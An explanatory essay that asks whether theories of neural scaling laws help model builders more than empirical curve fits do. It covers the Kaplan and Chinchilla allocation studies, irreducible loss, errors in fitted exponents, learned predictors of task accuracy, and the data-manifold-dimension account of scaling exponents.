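# Do theoretical explanations of neural scaling laws give builders more than empirical fits do?

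## What is a neural scaling law, and what would explaining it add?

A neural scaling law is a formula that relates a neural network's error to the resources used to train it. Bigger networks trained on more data make smaller errors, and over a wide range the improvement follows a power law, so every tenfold increase in resources shrinks the removable part of the error by the same factor. Hestness and colleagues published such curves for several machine-learning tasks in 2017, and Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI described them for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues note in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) that these curves now guide large training decisions across the AI industry.

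Most of these laws are empirical fits. A builder trains a number of small models, fits a curve to the results and extends it. Builders here are the people who design and train large models, and so decide on their size, data, architecture and training method. Theorists want to know why the curve has that shape. Their explanations now form a separate literature, but a builder who already has the curve may not need any of it.

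### The formula and its parts

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss, technically called cross-entropy, is the average of −log(p) on text it did not see in training, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2.3 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about one in ten, and a loss of 1.8 means about one in six.

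Three quantities measure scale. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. D is the number of tokens the model trains on. C is compute, the number of arithmetic operations in training, which is roughly 6ND for standard models trained on each token once. Training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^20 operations.

The basic scaling law in compute is

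L = E + K·C^(-a)

where L is the loss. The exponent a sets how fast loss falls as compute grows. The coefficient K shifts the whole curve up or down without changing that rate. E is the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of scale removes, and whatever lies above it is the reducible loss. Similar formulas hold for N and for D, each with its own constants.

E exists because text is not fully predictable. After "she ordered a cup of", both "tea" and "coffee" are reasonable, and even a perfect model could only give each its correct probability. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states as an exact identity that cross-entropy equals the entropy of the task (its built-in unpredictability) plus a term for the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020)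 calls these two parts the "irreducible" and "reducible" loss. It also states that reading E as entropy assumes an infinitely large model with unlimited data would match the true distribution exactly. In practice E is estimated from the fit, and Henighan and colleagues could not get a meaningful value of it for language.

Taking logarithms after subtracting E gives

log(L − E) = log K − a·log C

which is a straight line of slope −a on log-log axes. The subtraction matters. Suppose that E is 1.8, that a is 1/6 and that some model has a loss of 2.8, so that its reducible loss is 1.0. Two successive 64-fold increases in compute halve the reducible loss to 0.5 and then to 0.25, along a straight line. The total loss goes from 2.8 to 2.3 to 2.05, which on the same axes is a curve that flattens. Anyone who forgot about E and drew a line through the first two points would read off an exponent of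 about 0.047, less than a third of the true one. Researchers have made this mistake with real data. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found that leaving E out can easily make an exponent look less than half its size.

Calling the formula a "law" also overstates the evidence. The power law holds between a plateau, where a model has too little data to do better than guess, and the floor at E. Within that range, Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, tie an exponent to one family of models and the interval over which it was fitted. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, calls the formula a local empirical model, not a universal theorem. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) goes further and says the functional form itself may be an artifact of fits that were not flexible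 enough.

### What exponents and coefficients are worth

Under the formula, halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/a) times the compute, whatever the starting point. Cutting K by 10% lowers the reducible loss by 10% at every scale. With K unchanged, a builder would need (1/0.9)^(1/a) times the compute to get the same reduction.

| Exponent a | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss | Fall in reducible loss from a millionfold rise in compute | Compute equivalent of a 10% cut in K |
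|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2^20, about 1,000,000 times | 2-fold | 8.2 times |
| 1/6 | 64 times | 10-fold | 1.9 times |
| 1/5 | 32 times | about 16-fold | 1.7 times |

The exponent of 0.05 is roughly what Kaplan and colleagues reported for language models. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) used it to argue that scaling is predictable but very inefficient, since halving the loss took a million times the compute. That calculation treats the whole loss as reducible. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) accounts for the floor and gives an exponent of 1/6. This agrees with the 0.16 to 0.18 that Barkeshli and colleagues obtained from the data of the Chinchilla study, DeepMind's influential 2022 set of training runs. Part of the gap between a million and 64 therefore comes from how the two calculations treat the floor. A floor above zero can also explain the bend in the Chinchilla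 curve, which Forethought took as a sign of returns even worse than a power law, because the total loss levels off while the reducible loss keeps falling as a power law.

Lowering the coefficient K gives the same proportional gain at every scale, while raising the exponent a gives a larger gain the further one scales. At a = 1/6, the 10% cut in K has the same effect as 1.9 times the compute, both for a student with one graphics card and for the largest laboratory. Suppose two recipes start from the same loss, one with an exponent of 1/6 and the other with 1/5. After a thousandfold increase in compute, the 1/6 recipe would need four times as much compute as the 1/5 recipe to reach the same loss. After a millionfold increase, it would need sixteen times as much.

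Both kinds of gain occur in practice. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than the older LSTM design to reach a modest loss target and 29 times less to reach a stricter one, so its advantage grew with scale. The choice between two standard optimizers, the procedures that adjust the parameters during training, seemed to make the same proportional difference at every scale. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) separates the two effects in one set of experiments. Sharing weights between parts of the network increases the compute needed by a fixed factor, while the advantage of growing the model rises from 1.09-fold to 1.16-fold as compute increases. These effects are much smaller than that of the move to the transformer.

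Most progress between such moves seems to have come from lowering K. Forethought cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year, and describes this as a falling constant in front of an unchanged scaling relation. At a = 1/6, a threefold saving in compute corresponds to cutting K by about 17%. Small cuts in K are therefore valuable, and a theory that helped builders make them would be useful even if the exponent stayed the same.

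### Fitting a curve and explaining it

Many laws of physics began as fits to data. Kepler found the relation between a planet's distance from the Sun and the length of its year by working through tables of observations, and decades later Newton derived it from gravity. The derivation added little for anyone who only wanted the next position of Mars, but it extended to cases outside the tables, such as moons and comets, and showed when the simple rule would fail. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) compare scaling laws to the laws of Boyle and Ohm, and expect explanations to follow. But when they ask why loss falls as a power law and what determines the exponent, they answer, "We still do not know." They also concede that theory plays little role in the daily practice of deep learning.

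*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) separates the question of why power laws appear from the question of which features of data and models determine their exponents. It is possible to answer one without the other, but sometimes a single argument answers both. If a model's predictions converge smoothly as its data become unlimited, then training on a finite sample adds random variation to them. The variance shrinks in proportion to 1/D, where D is the size of the dataset, and the excess loss shrinks with it. The result is a power law with an exponent of exactly 1, so nobody needs to measure anything to predict the exponent. But many observed exponents are well below 1, and for these the paper's theory gives a power law whose exponent depends on a property of the data. The theory explains the form, but it predicts the exponent only once somebody has measured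 that property without using the loss curve.

Many explanations have trouble meeting that last condition. A theory with one adjustable quantity can reproduce any exponent that has already been measured, because one can choose the quantity to fit. Simon and colleagues judge that no existing framework robustly predicts exponents in advance across realistic settings. The closest attempt they mention is by Cagnetta and colleagues, who claim to be the first to predict how loss scales with data from measured statistics of text, with no free parameters, for models trained on two text collections. Liu and Gore take nearly the opposite view, that general features of today's language models fix the exponents whatever the details of the text, and that the coefficients therefore deserve study instead. If they are right, builders should not expect better data to improve the exponent.

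### Three uses, and a test

A builder can use a scaling law in three ways. One is to forecast loss at a scale nobody has yet trained at. The builder estimates E, K and a from pilot runs, then puts the planned compute into the formula. The forecast becomes less reliable the further it extrapolates. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, an error of 0.01 in the exponent changes the predicted reducible loss by about 7%, which at a = 1/6 is equivalent to misjudging the compute by a factor of about 1.5. Zhao and Ren recommend holding back some pilot scales to check the fit, but no pilot run can rule out a change of slope beyond the largest one. A trustworthy theory could determine the exponent independently, or predict where the slope should change.

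Allocation means dividing a fixed compute budget, mainly between a larger model and more training data. Suppose, as Liu and Gore do, that the reducible loss is the sum of a model-size term c_N/N^(1/3) and a data term c_D/D^(1/3). If the budget fixes the product ND, the loss is lowest when the two terms are equal. N and D then both grow as the square root of compute, so the reducible loss falls with compute with an exponent of 1/6. The best number of tokens per parameter is (c_D/c_N)^3, which depends only on the coefficients, and a 10% rise in c_D/c_N raises it by about a third. Empirical fits can supply these numbers too, although the Kaplan and Chinchilla studies recommended different splits.

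The remaining use is changing the recipe to lower the loss. A fit can only evaluate a change that somebody has already thought of and tried, and it can mislead when the pilot runs are small. For example, a new recipe might have a reducible loss 20% worse than the standard one at pilot scale but an exponent of 1/5 instead of 1/6. It would overtake the standard recipe at about 240 times the pilot's compute, or at about 190,000 times if it started 50% worse. A builder who compared the two at a single small size would reject the recipe that scales better, and one who compared slopes would have to detect a difference of about 8% in reducible loss for each tenfold increase in compute. An explanation of what sets the exponent could, in principle, identify such a recipe before anyone had trained it. Barkeshli and colleagues, all three of whom worked at Meta, give this as the practical reason to want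 an explanation, since whoever knows what sets the exponents may learn how far they can be raised.

To judge whether a theory has provided any of these benefits, we can ask whether it predicted something before anyone measured it, whether it changed a builder's decision, and whether cheap experiments could have led to the same decision.

Asking whether a theory predicted a result rules out explanations made to fit a known answer. Whether it changes a builder's decisions is a stricter test, since correctly deriving an exponent that everyone had already measured adds nothing to the fit for the builder. The hardest test is whether it improves on small experiments, because small training runs are builders' ordinary tool and work well for many purposes. If a theory recommends a learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) that an afternoon of trials on a small model would also have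 found, the builder gains only the time those trials would have taken. Theory is most likely to help where small runs are unreliable guides to large ones, or where there are too many possible designs to try. It may also help somewhat by showing builders which small experiment to run.

The answers matter to people who worry about how fast AI capabilities are growing, as well as to builders. Simon and colleagues give two reasons to pursue a theory of deep learning, which are better performance at a fixed compute budget and firmer foundations for oversight. Forethought describes the outcome that would worry cautious people most, in which someone discovers an architecture with much stronger returns to scale and the industry then runs it in existing data centres. A theory that showed builders how to raise the exponent would lead to this outcome, but the risk would be much lower with a theory that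 only explained curves they had already fitted.

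## How much can builders do with an empirical fit alone?

Builders have made some of their most expensive decisions using only fitted curves. The best-documented case is how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues persuaded the field to put most of the budget into larger models, and two years later a team at DeepMind persuaded it to build smaller models and train them for longer, though neither group knew why loss follows a power law.

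### Two fits and what builders did with them

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages linked on Reddit. When only model size N limited performance, loss fell as N^(-0.076), so doubling the parameters cut it by about 5%. Loss fell as D^(-0.095) when only the amount of data D was the limit, and as C^(-0.050) when compute C was used optimally. None of these formulas included an irreducible loss. The shape of the network made little difference. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers, so builders had little need to worry about depth and width.

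The advice on allocation had larger consequences. The best model size grew with compute C as C^0.73, and the best amount of data only as C^0.27. By this rule, a builder with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger, use 1.9 times the data, and stop training while the loss was still about 10% above where it would eventually settle. The large models of the next two years fit this pattern. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Gopher had 280 billion, and Megatron-Turing had 530 billion, but all three trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

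*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), known as the Chinchilla study, reopened the question of how to divide compute between parameters and training tokens. It used more than 400 training runs, with models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. The team estimated the best model size for a given amount of compute, C, in three ways. First, they used the training curves to find the model with the lowest loss at each amount of compute, and the best size grew as C^0.50. Second, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets and located the size with the lowest loss, which gave C^0.49. Third, they fitted a formula for the loss to all the completed runs, which gave C^0.46. By all three methods, parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate as compute increases.

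They then tested the advice on Gopher's compute budget of 5.76 × 10^23 operations, about 190 times larger than the largest of those nine. The fits implied that this much compute would produce a better model if the model had 40 to 70 billion parameters. The team trained one with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens and named it Chinchilla. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher, and at a quarter of the size it took much less compute to run. Chinchilla also used a different optimizer and a slightly different way of splitting text into tokens, so the comparison was not perfectly clean. Hoffmann and colleagues also concede that they had only two comparable runs at that scale. But they predicted before the run that the smaller model would do better, and it did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting rule of thumb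 as about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with only one or two for GPT-3 and Gopher.

### Working out the allocation

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where A/N^α is the model-size term and B/D^β is the data term. Since C ≈ 6ND, a builder with a fixed budget who chooses N has also chosen D = C/(6N). Substituting this gives

L(N) = E + A·N^(-α) + B·(6N/C)^β

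A larger model shrinks the middle term and increases the last one. The loss is lowest where the two effects cancel, which happens when

α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

Solving for N and D gives

N_opt = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D_opt = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), with G = (αA/(βB))^(1/(α+β))

The reducible loss then falls with compute C as C^(-αβ/(α+β)), and the best model size grows as C^(β/(α+β)), where β is the data exponent. If β is small, extra data lowers the loss slowly, so the builder must put a larger share of any added compute into data to keep the two loss terms in balance.

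The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They make the best model size grow as C^0.45, where the exponent is β/(α + β). In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed part of the data and could not recover these constants. They also disputed the error bars, which ran from 0.454 to 0.455 for an exponent estimated from a few hundred runs. When Barkeshli and colleagues ran the replication's code on its data, they obtained α = 0.35 and β = 0.37, which makes the best model size grow as C^0.51. As budgets grow, the best number of tokens per parameter rises with the published constants but falls slightly with the refitted ones.

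The table shows the advice for Gopher's compute budget and for one a hundred times larger. The figures for Kaplan's law are extrapolated, using the exponent of 0.73, from the 4.68 billion parameters that Hoffmann and colleagues derived from that law for a budget of 10^21 operations.

| Fit | Growth of best model size | Gopher's budget | Tokens per parameter | 100 times Gopher's budget | Tokens per parameter |
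|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | C^0.73 | 480 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 0.4 | 14 trillion parameters, 690 billion tokens | 0.05 |
| Chinchilla, training curves | C^0.50 | 67 billion parameters, 1.5 trillion tokens | 22 | 670 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 22 |
| Chinchilla, formula with published constants | C^0.45 | 32 billion parameters, 3.0 trillion tokens | 93 | 260 billion parameters, 37 trillion tokens | 145 |
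| Chinchilla, formula refitted | C^0.51 | 73 billion parameters, 1.3 trillion tokens | 18 | 780 billion parameters, 12 trillion tokens | 16 |

The refitted formula agrees well with the training curves. The published constants give a model less than half the size at Gopher's budget and a third of the size at the larger budget. Hoffmann and colleagues used this method to put the best size for Gopher's budget at 40 billion parameters, but their published exponents, rounded to two decimals, give 32 billion.

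If the refitted formula is right, following Kaplan's law at Gopher's budget would leave the reducible loss 24% above the best achievable, equivalent to wasting about 70% of the compute. At the larger budget the waste would exceed 90%, because the effect of an error in an exponent grows with scale. Gopher's actual split was less extreme and wasted about half. A builder who trusted the published Chinchilla constants at the larger budget would waste about a third. All these figures extrapolate the formula well beyond the runs it was fitted to, so only their rough size is meaningful. But they suggest that a better fit, with no theory of where exponents come from, helped the builders of the largest models at least as much as doubling their compute would have.

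Small errors in model size waste much less compute. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. The error in the published constants did not harm Chinchilla either, because the team chose a size at the upper end of its estimates, close to what the two other methods gave.

A builder may also want something other than the lowest loss for a given training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for that purpose, and that builders train small models for much longer because they are cheap to run. The same formula covers this case. If a builder halves the 73-billion-parameter model in the last row of the table, the smaller model needs about 2.5 times as many tokens to reach the same loss, which takes 26% more training compute. Running a model takes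 about two operations per parameter for each token, so the smaller model uses less compute overall after about two trillion tokens of use.

### Settling the disagreement

Two careful studies of the same kind of model gave builders very different advice. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to the learning rate, which builders usually lower gradually during training. Kaplan and colleagues had spread this decline over about 130 billion tokens for all their models and used losses from partway through. A model stopped partway has not yet trained at a low learning rate, so its loss is higher than it would be if the decline had finished by then. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this made short training runs look less effective than they are and shifted the advice towards larger models. They also trained one model of each recommended size with 10^21 operations, and the model of the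 size they recommended, 2.8 billion parameters, outperformed the one of the size Kaplan and colleagues recommended, 4.7 billion.

Porian and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, first reproduced the old result. They copied Kaplan's batch size (the amount of text the model processes between adjustments) and learning-rate schedule, and left the network's output layer out of the parameter count. This gave an exponent close to the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had found before correcting for batch size. The schedule began with a warmup of 1.57 billion tokens, during which the learning rate climbs from zero. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 50 million parameters needs only one billion tokens, so its training would end before the warmup did. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of the scaling literature,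 lists the warmup, the parameter count and the training hyperparameters among the main causes of the discrepancy that Porian and colleagues isolated.

An empirical fit depends on whether the parameter count, N, includes embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the network. Kaplan and colleagues had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and left the table of embeddings out of N. A network with 6 layers and a width of 512 has about 19 million parameters outside that table and 26 million in it. In a network with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, the table holds only 5% of the parameters. From the smaller network to the larger, N rises 78-fold without the table and 35-fold with it. A builder who leaves the table out will therefore think that the best model size grows faster with compute than it does.

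Barkeshli and colleagues showed that the choice of whether to count embedding parameters can account for much of the disagreement between the Kaplan and Chinchilla studies. They trained two-layer transformers on passages of 100 tokens. When they counted embeddings, the best model size and amount of data grew with compute at nearly the same rate, as in the Chinchilla study. Without embeddings, the exponents were 0.74 for model size, almost exactly Kaplan's value, and 0.39 for data. These numbers are rough, since they add up to 1.13 and should add up to about 1. Still, the team obtained both results without changing the learning-rate schedule, which weakens Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation that the schedule caused the disagreement, at least for shallow networks.

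More careful training runs and counting thus resolved the dispute without anyone having to explain the power law. Theory did contribute to the formulas. Hoffmann and colleagues arrived at theirs by splitting the error into one part due to the size of the network and another due to the limited number of training steps. From known theorems about simpler settings, they expected both parts to shrink with an exponent of about 1/2. The fitted exponents were 0.34 and 0.28. The theory was a reasonable guide to the form of the curve, but anyone who had used its exponents to plan a large model would have been far too optimistic.

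### Where fits mislead

Kaplan's exponent for model size is 0.076, while the refitted Chinchilla formula has 0.35. Much of this gap probably exists because Kaplan's fit omits the irreducible loss, which makes the exponent look too small. With unlimited data, the Chinchilla formula gives a loss of 2.61 at 100 million parameters and 2.17 at a billion, and a straight line through these two points on log-log axes has an exponent of 0.08. The comparison with Kaplan's value is rough, because the two teams used different text and counted parameters differently. Kaplan and colleagues did not see their curves flatten, although they knew that this had to happen eventually. For six models of the open Pythia family, Barkeshli and colleagues found that omitting the irreducible loss also made the squared error of the fit almost ten times larger.

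The formula's functional form may also be wrong. Barkeshli and colleagues took the 245 Chinchilla runs that the replication had recovered, dropped five outliers, and repeatedly fitted 80% of the rest to predict the remaining 20%. A small neural network that received only N and D had a little over half the squared error of the Chinchilla formula. When they fitted each model size separately, the data exponent ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, so the formula's single β may be an average of exponents that differ between model sizes. They advise builders to replace the formula with standard machine-learning methods.

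The evidence doesn't fully support that advice. A random split mostly tests how well a method predicts results within the range of existing runs, but a builder planning a large model needs predictions beyond that range. The better fit also made little difference to the allocation, since the best model size grew as C^0.48 instead of C^0.51. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with one that lets model size and data interact. On one large collection of runs, the second formula had about half the error of Chinchilla within the fitted range and a third of the error for larger models. At the furthest extrapolation, the two were almost equal, with an error of 2.32 for the second formula and 2.46 for Chinchilla.

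Outsiders often cannot check which of these problems affects a published fit. Li and colleagues examined 51 papers on scaling, of which 45 gave a quantified law. Only 28 described how they fitted the curve, 19 shared their analysis code, and 17 provided the scores or the models themselves. Fifteen did not explain how they counted parameters or operations, a choice that helped cause the disagreement between Kaplan and Chinchilla. Most of the papers that reported the number of data points behind a fit used fewer than 50, and only 13 of the 51 trained any model with more than two billion parameters. The survey found no agreement on how far beyond the data a builder can trust a fit.

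A fit also depends on the training recipe, and some changes to the recipe matter more than others. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their fixed-budget experiment on a different web collection and on computer code, the best model size grew as C^0.50 and C^0.53, so the advice held. Barkeshli and colleagues got a different result with maximal update parameterization, a rule for adjusting a network's initial weights and learning rates as it gets wider. In their small transformers, the exponent for model size was about 0.5 instead of 0.35, and the best model size grew as only C^0.42. A builder using this method would want more tokens per parameter as budgets grew. But the experiments also differed in batch size and passage length, and the team calls the evidence preliminary.

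Even at a single scale, a builder who compares two training recipes partway through a run can pick the worse one. Chinchilla's optimizer, AdamW, overtook the older Adam only about 80% of the way through the training schedule, but it finished clearly ahead.

### From loss to performance on tasks

Users care about whether a model can answer questions or write working code, and loss measures that only indirectly. As models grow, their accuracy improves steadily on some tasks, levels off on others, and falls on a few. To predict accuracy on a task, builders usually fit an S-shaped (logistic) curve that converts average loss into accuracy. Averaging discards information, since two models with the same average loss can be good at predicting different tokens.

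Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, replaced the curve with a neural network that learns from past training runs. Its inputs are a partly trained model's accuracy at each checkpoint so far, the amount of compute between checkpoints, and the probabilities the model currently assigns to 256,000 tokens of text. It estimates a range for the accuracy at any later point. The team trained it on 144 public runs, covering six model sizes from 90 million to one billion parameters and 24 datasets, with scores on 66 tasks. They tested it on runs it had not been trained on, and had it predict the rest of each run from the first 20%.

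The network that Hu and colleagues trained predicted task scores with an average error of 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for logistic curves, even though the team gave the curves the true later loss. It picked the better of two training runs 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the curves and 50% for chance. It also worked on models of up to 12 billion parameters and on one that was not a pure transformer. On these unfamiliar models, the logistic curves had about four times their error on familiar ones. Hu and colleagues also held back 13 tasks from training, and the network predicted them better than logistic curves fitted to those tasks. Its uncertainty estimates were sound too, since 77.6% of the true scores fell within a range that should hold 80%.

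About 90% of the improvement came from replacing the curve with a network that takes the model's past accuracy as input, and the remaining 10% from using individual token probabilities. The network's advantage is therefore partly due to extra information, because the logistic curves don't use past accuracy. The method also needs data from the first fifth of a run, so it can help a builder decide whether to continue training a model but not whether to start. All 66 tasks were classification tasks, in which a model chooses among given answers. Within those limits, the method is better than every simple formula it was compared with, and it contains no explanation of scaling. To improve on builders' forecasts, a theory now has to beat learned predictors of this kind as well as the Chinchilla formula.

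### Questions a fit cannot answer

Kaplan and colleagues could tell from their own curves that their scaling laws must eventually fail. If training data D grow with compute C as C^0.27, and the data-limited loss falls as D^(-0.095), then loss can fall no faster than about C^(-0.03). Yet their curve for compute fell as C^(-0.05). The two curves cross at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, and beyond that point the compute curve gives a lower loss than the data allow. The team could only guess at what would happen there. One guess was that models would by then have extracted all the reliable information in text. Hoffmann and colleagues faced a similar puzzle when the best model size grew a little more slowly at their largest compute budgets than at smaller ones. They warned that they might still be overestimating the best size of large models, and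 left the slowdown for later work.

Kaplan and colleagues wrote that without a theory it was hard to know when to trust their scaling laws. They hoped for a theory from which the laws could be derived, just as statistical mechanics derives the measured thermodynamic behaviour of gases from the motion of their molecules.

A fit is even less help to a builder who wants a better exponent. Hoffmann and colleagues urged designers of future models to raise both α and β, but their 400 runs did not show how. A builder deciding whether to change the data or the network needs to know which one is keeping the exponent low, and a curve fitted to a single combination of data and network cannot separate their effects.

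## Does the dimension of the data set the exponent?

In one of the earliest explanations of scaling laws, *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) argued that the exponent depends mainly on the number of independent directions in which the data vary. A photograph of a face with a million pixels has a million coordinates. But if the photographs in a collection differ only in the angle of the head and the brightness of the lamp, two numbers identify any one of them. The pictures then lie on a two-dimensional surface, or manifold, in a million-dimensional space. The number of independent directions along the manifold is the intrinsic dimension, d.

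### From regions to an exponent

Suppose a network has to learn some quantity that varies smoothly over such a surface. With N parameters it can divide the surface into roughly N regions and make a separate, simple prediction in each. If the surface has size 1 and each region has width s, it takes about s^(-d) regions to cover it, so

N = s^(-d), or s = N^(-1/d)

The error depends on how much the true quantity changes within a region. If the network predicts a single constant there, the error is proportional to s. But many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive inputs on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, and these networks compute functions made of linear pieces. A linear piece can match the slope of the true function as well as its value. Only the curvature is left over, and the resulting error is proportional to s². The squared error is then proportional to s⁴, which gives

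L ∝ s⁴ = N^(-4/d)

The exponent is therefore 4/d. On a two-dimensional surface, going from 100 regions to 400 halves their width and cuts the squared error 16-fold. On a 20-dimensional surface, the same improvement takes 2^20 (about a million) times as many regions.

Language models minimize cross-entropy instead of squared error, but the two behave alike when the model's probabilities are close to the true ones. If the true probability of a token is p and the model gives it p + δ, the reducible cross-entropy is approximately the sum of δ²/(2p) over all tokens. The terms proportional to δ cancel because both sets of probabilities sum to one. If δ shrinks as s², the reducible loss again shrinks as s⁴.

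Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 for language models would then imply a dimension of 4/0.076, or about 53. Halving the width of the regions would take about nine million billion (2^53) times as many parameters. This also suggests why power laws hold over such wide ranges. If loss falls gradually as the regions shrink, high-dimensional data should give a smooth curve over many orders of magnitude, because each halving of the width takes 2^d times as many parameters.

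### Measuring dimension and exponent separately

To measure d without using the loss curve, Sharma and Kaplan looked at a trained network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. The activations in the last hidden layer turn each input into a point, and they estimated d from the distances between each point and its two nearest neighbours. The share of points whose second neighbour is more than μ times as far away as the first is μ^(-d). In two dimensions, half of the points have a second neighbour at least 41% further away than the first. In 50 dimensions, half have one at least 1.4% further away, so small distortions matter much more. On artificial data, the method was fairly accurate up to about 20 dimensions and usually underestimated d beyond that. In the journal version, *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension*, Sharma and Kaplan (2022) point out that principal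 component analysis, the standard way of counting directions, is no substitute. It counts flat directions, and a curved surface extends into more of them than it has dimensions.

The cleanest test used artificial tasks, in which a randomly initialized "teacher" network computed a function of between 2 and 19 inputs. "Student" networks of many sizes learned to imitate it from unlimited data. Sharma and Kaplan measured the exponent α from the students' losses and the dimension d from their activations. 4/α was close to d for both squared error and cross-entropy. The number of inputs matched less closely, at about 5.5/α. Sharma and Kaplan suspected that random teachers were too simple to use all their inputs fully. When they chose the most nonlinear of 5,000 candidate teachers, the factor fell from 5.5 to 4.6.

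Two further predictions were confirmed in experiments. If the loss is the error raised to a power p, the exponent should be 2p/d, and the measured exponent matched this on a task with a dimension of about 7. The theory also predicts that when a task splits into independent parts, the part with the largest dimension sets the exponent, because a network can learn the parts separately. One teacher added a function of three inputs to a function of six others. The measured dimension was roughly the sum for the two parts, but the exponent matched the larger part alone. Sharma and Kaplan therefore treat 4/d as a lower bound on the exponent, which data with a simple structure can exceed.

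The image results were encouraging but less tidy. For small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, 4/α agreed well with the measured dimension. Other researchers using stronger networks on the same images had found an exponent of about 0.5 for the error rate and a dimension of about 8, which is also consistent with an exponent of 4/d. The power laws were less clear on three other image datasets.

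### The dimension of text

Language fitted the theory poorly. Sharma and Kaplan measured the activations of a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters on the last token of 10,000 different texts, and found a dimension of at least 90, whereas the exponent implied 53. This satisfies the lower bound but does not predict the exponent. The first attention layer gave a value between 50 and 80, which would have matched, but they chose not to use it because that layer does not yet hold the information behind the model's prediction. When they took all their points from a single passage of 1,024 tokens, the dimension was only about 7. They concluded that text may not have a single intrinsic dimension.

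The mismatch grows once the fit includes an irreducible loss. The refitted Chinchilla formula has a model-size exponent of 0.35, which implies a dimension of about 11. A dimension of 90 guarantees an exponent of at least 0.044, so the bound still holds, but the fitted exponent is about eight times larger. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) uses 2/d instead of 4/d and infers a dimension of about 5.7 from the Chinchilla results. It attributes the higher dimension implied by Kaplan's exponent to undertrained large models, though the lack of an irreducible loss in Kaplan's fit seems a more likely cause.

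Havrilla and Liao (2024) reported a more favourable result in *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*. They proved error bounds for transformers on data of low dimension d, with exponents of 2β/d for model size and 2β/(2β + d) for dataset size. β, which they set to 1, measures how smooth the target function is. They then trained 125-million-parameter models on web text, database code and Tiny Stories, a collection of simple synthetic stories. The data exponents they predicted from measured dimensions were within 0.02 of the observed ones, and Tiny Stories had the largest exponent, as predicted.

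This is weaker evidence than it sounds. All three observed exponents lay between 0.10 and 0.15, so guessing 0.125 each time would have come within 0.025. The team also fitted straight lines to the total loss, which probably made the observed exponents too small. The agreement was worse for model size. Their dimension of 15.6 for web text implies an exponent of 0.13, but the observed value they took from Kaplan and colleagues was 0.076.

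| Basis of the estimate | Dimension of text |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's exponent, using 4/α | 53 |
| Refitted Chinchilla exponent, using 4/α | 11 |
| Chinchilla exponent, using 2/α (*The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning*) | 5.7 |
| Activations from many different texts (Sharma and Kaplan) | at least 90 |
| Activations from one passage (Sharma and Kaplan) | about 7 |
| Activations from many texts, different estimator (Havrilla and Liao) | 13 to 20 |

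Part of the gap between 90 and the range of 13 to 20 probably comes from how the dimension was estimated. Havrilla and Liao used a maximum-likelihood estimator. When Sharma and Kaplan tried one on GPT-2, it gave lower values in the later layers, which they took to be underestimates. With so many candidate dimensions and two formulas to choose from, a theorist could match almost any exponent after the fact.

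### Four regimes

Sharma and Kaplan's theory covers only model size. Bahri and colleagues extended it to data. With D training examples scattered over the surface, the distance from a new input to the nearest example shrinks as D^(-1/d). If the network has learned its examples and varies smoothly between them, the argument about regions applies again and the exponent is about 4/d. Bahri and colleagues call this scaling resolution-limited, because the loss depends on how finely the examples or the parameters divide the surface.

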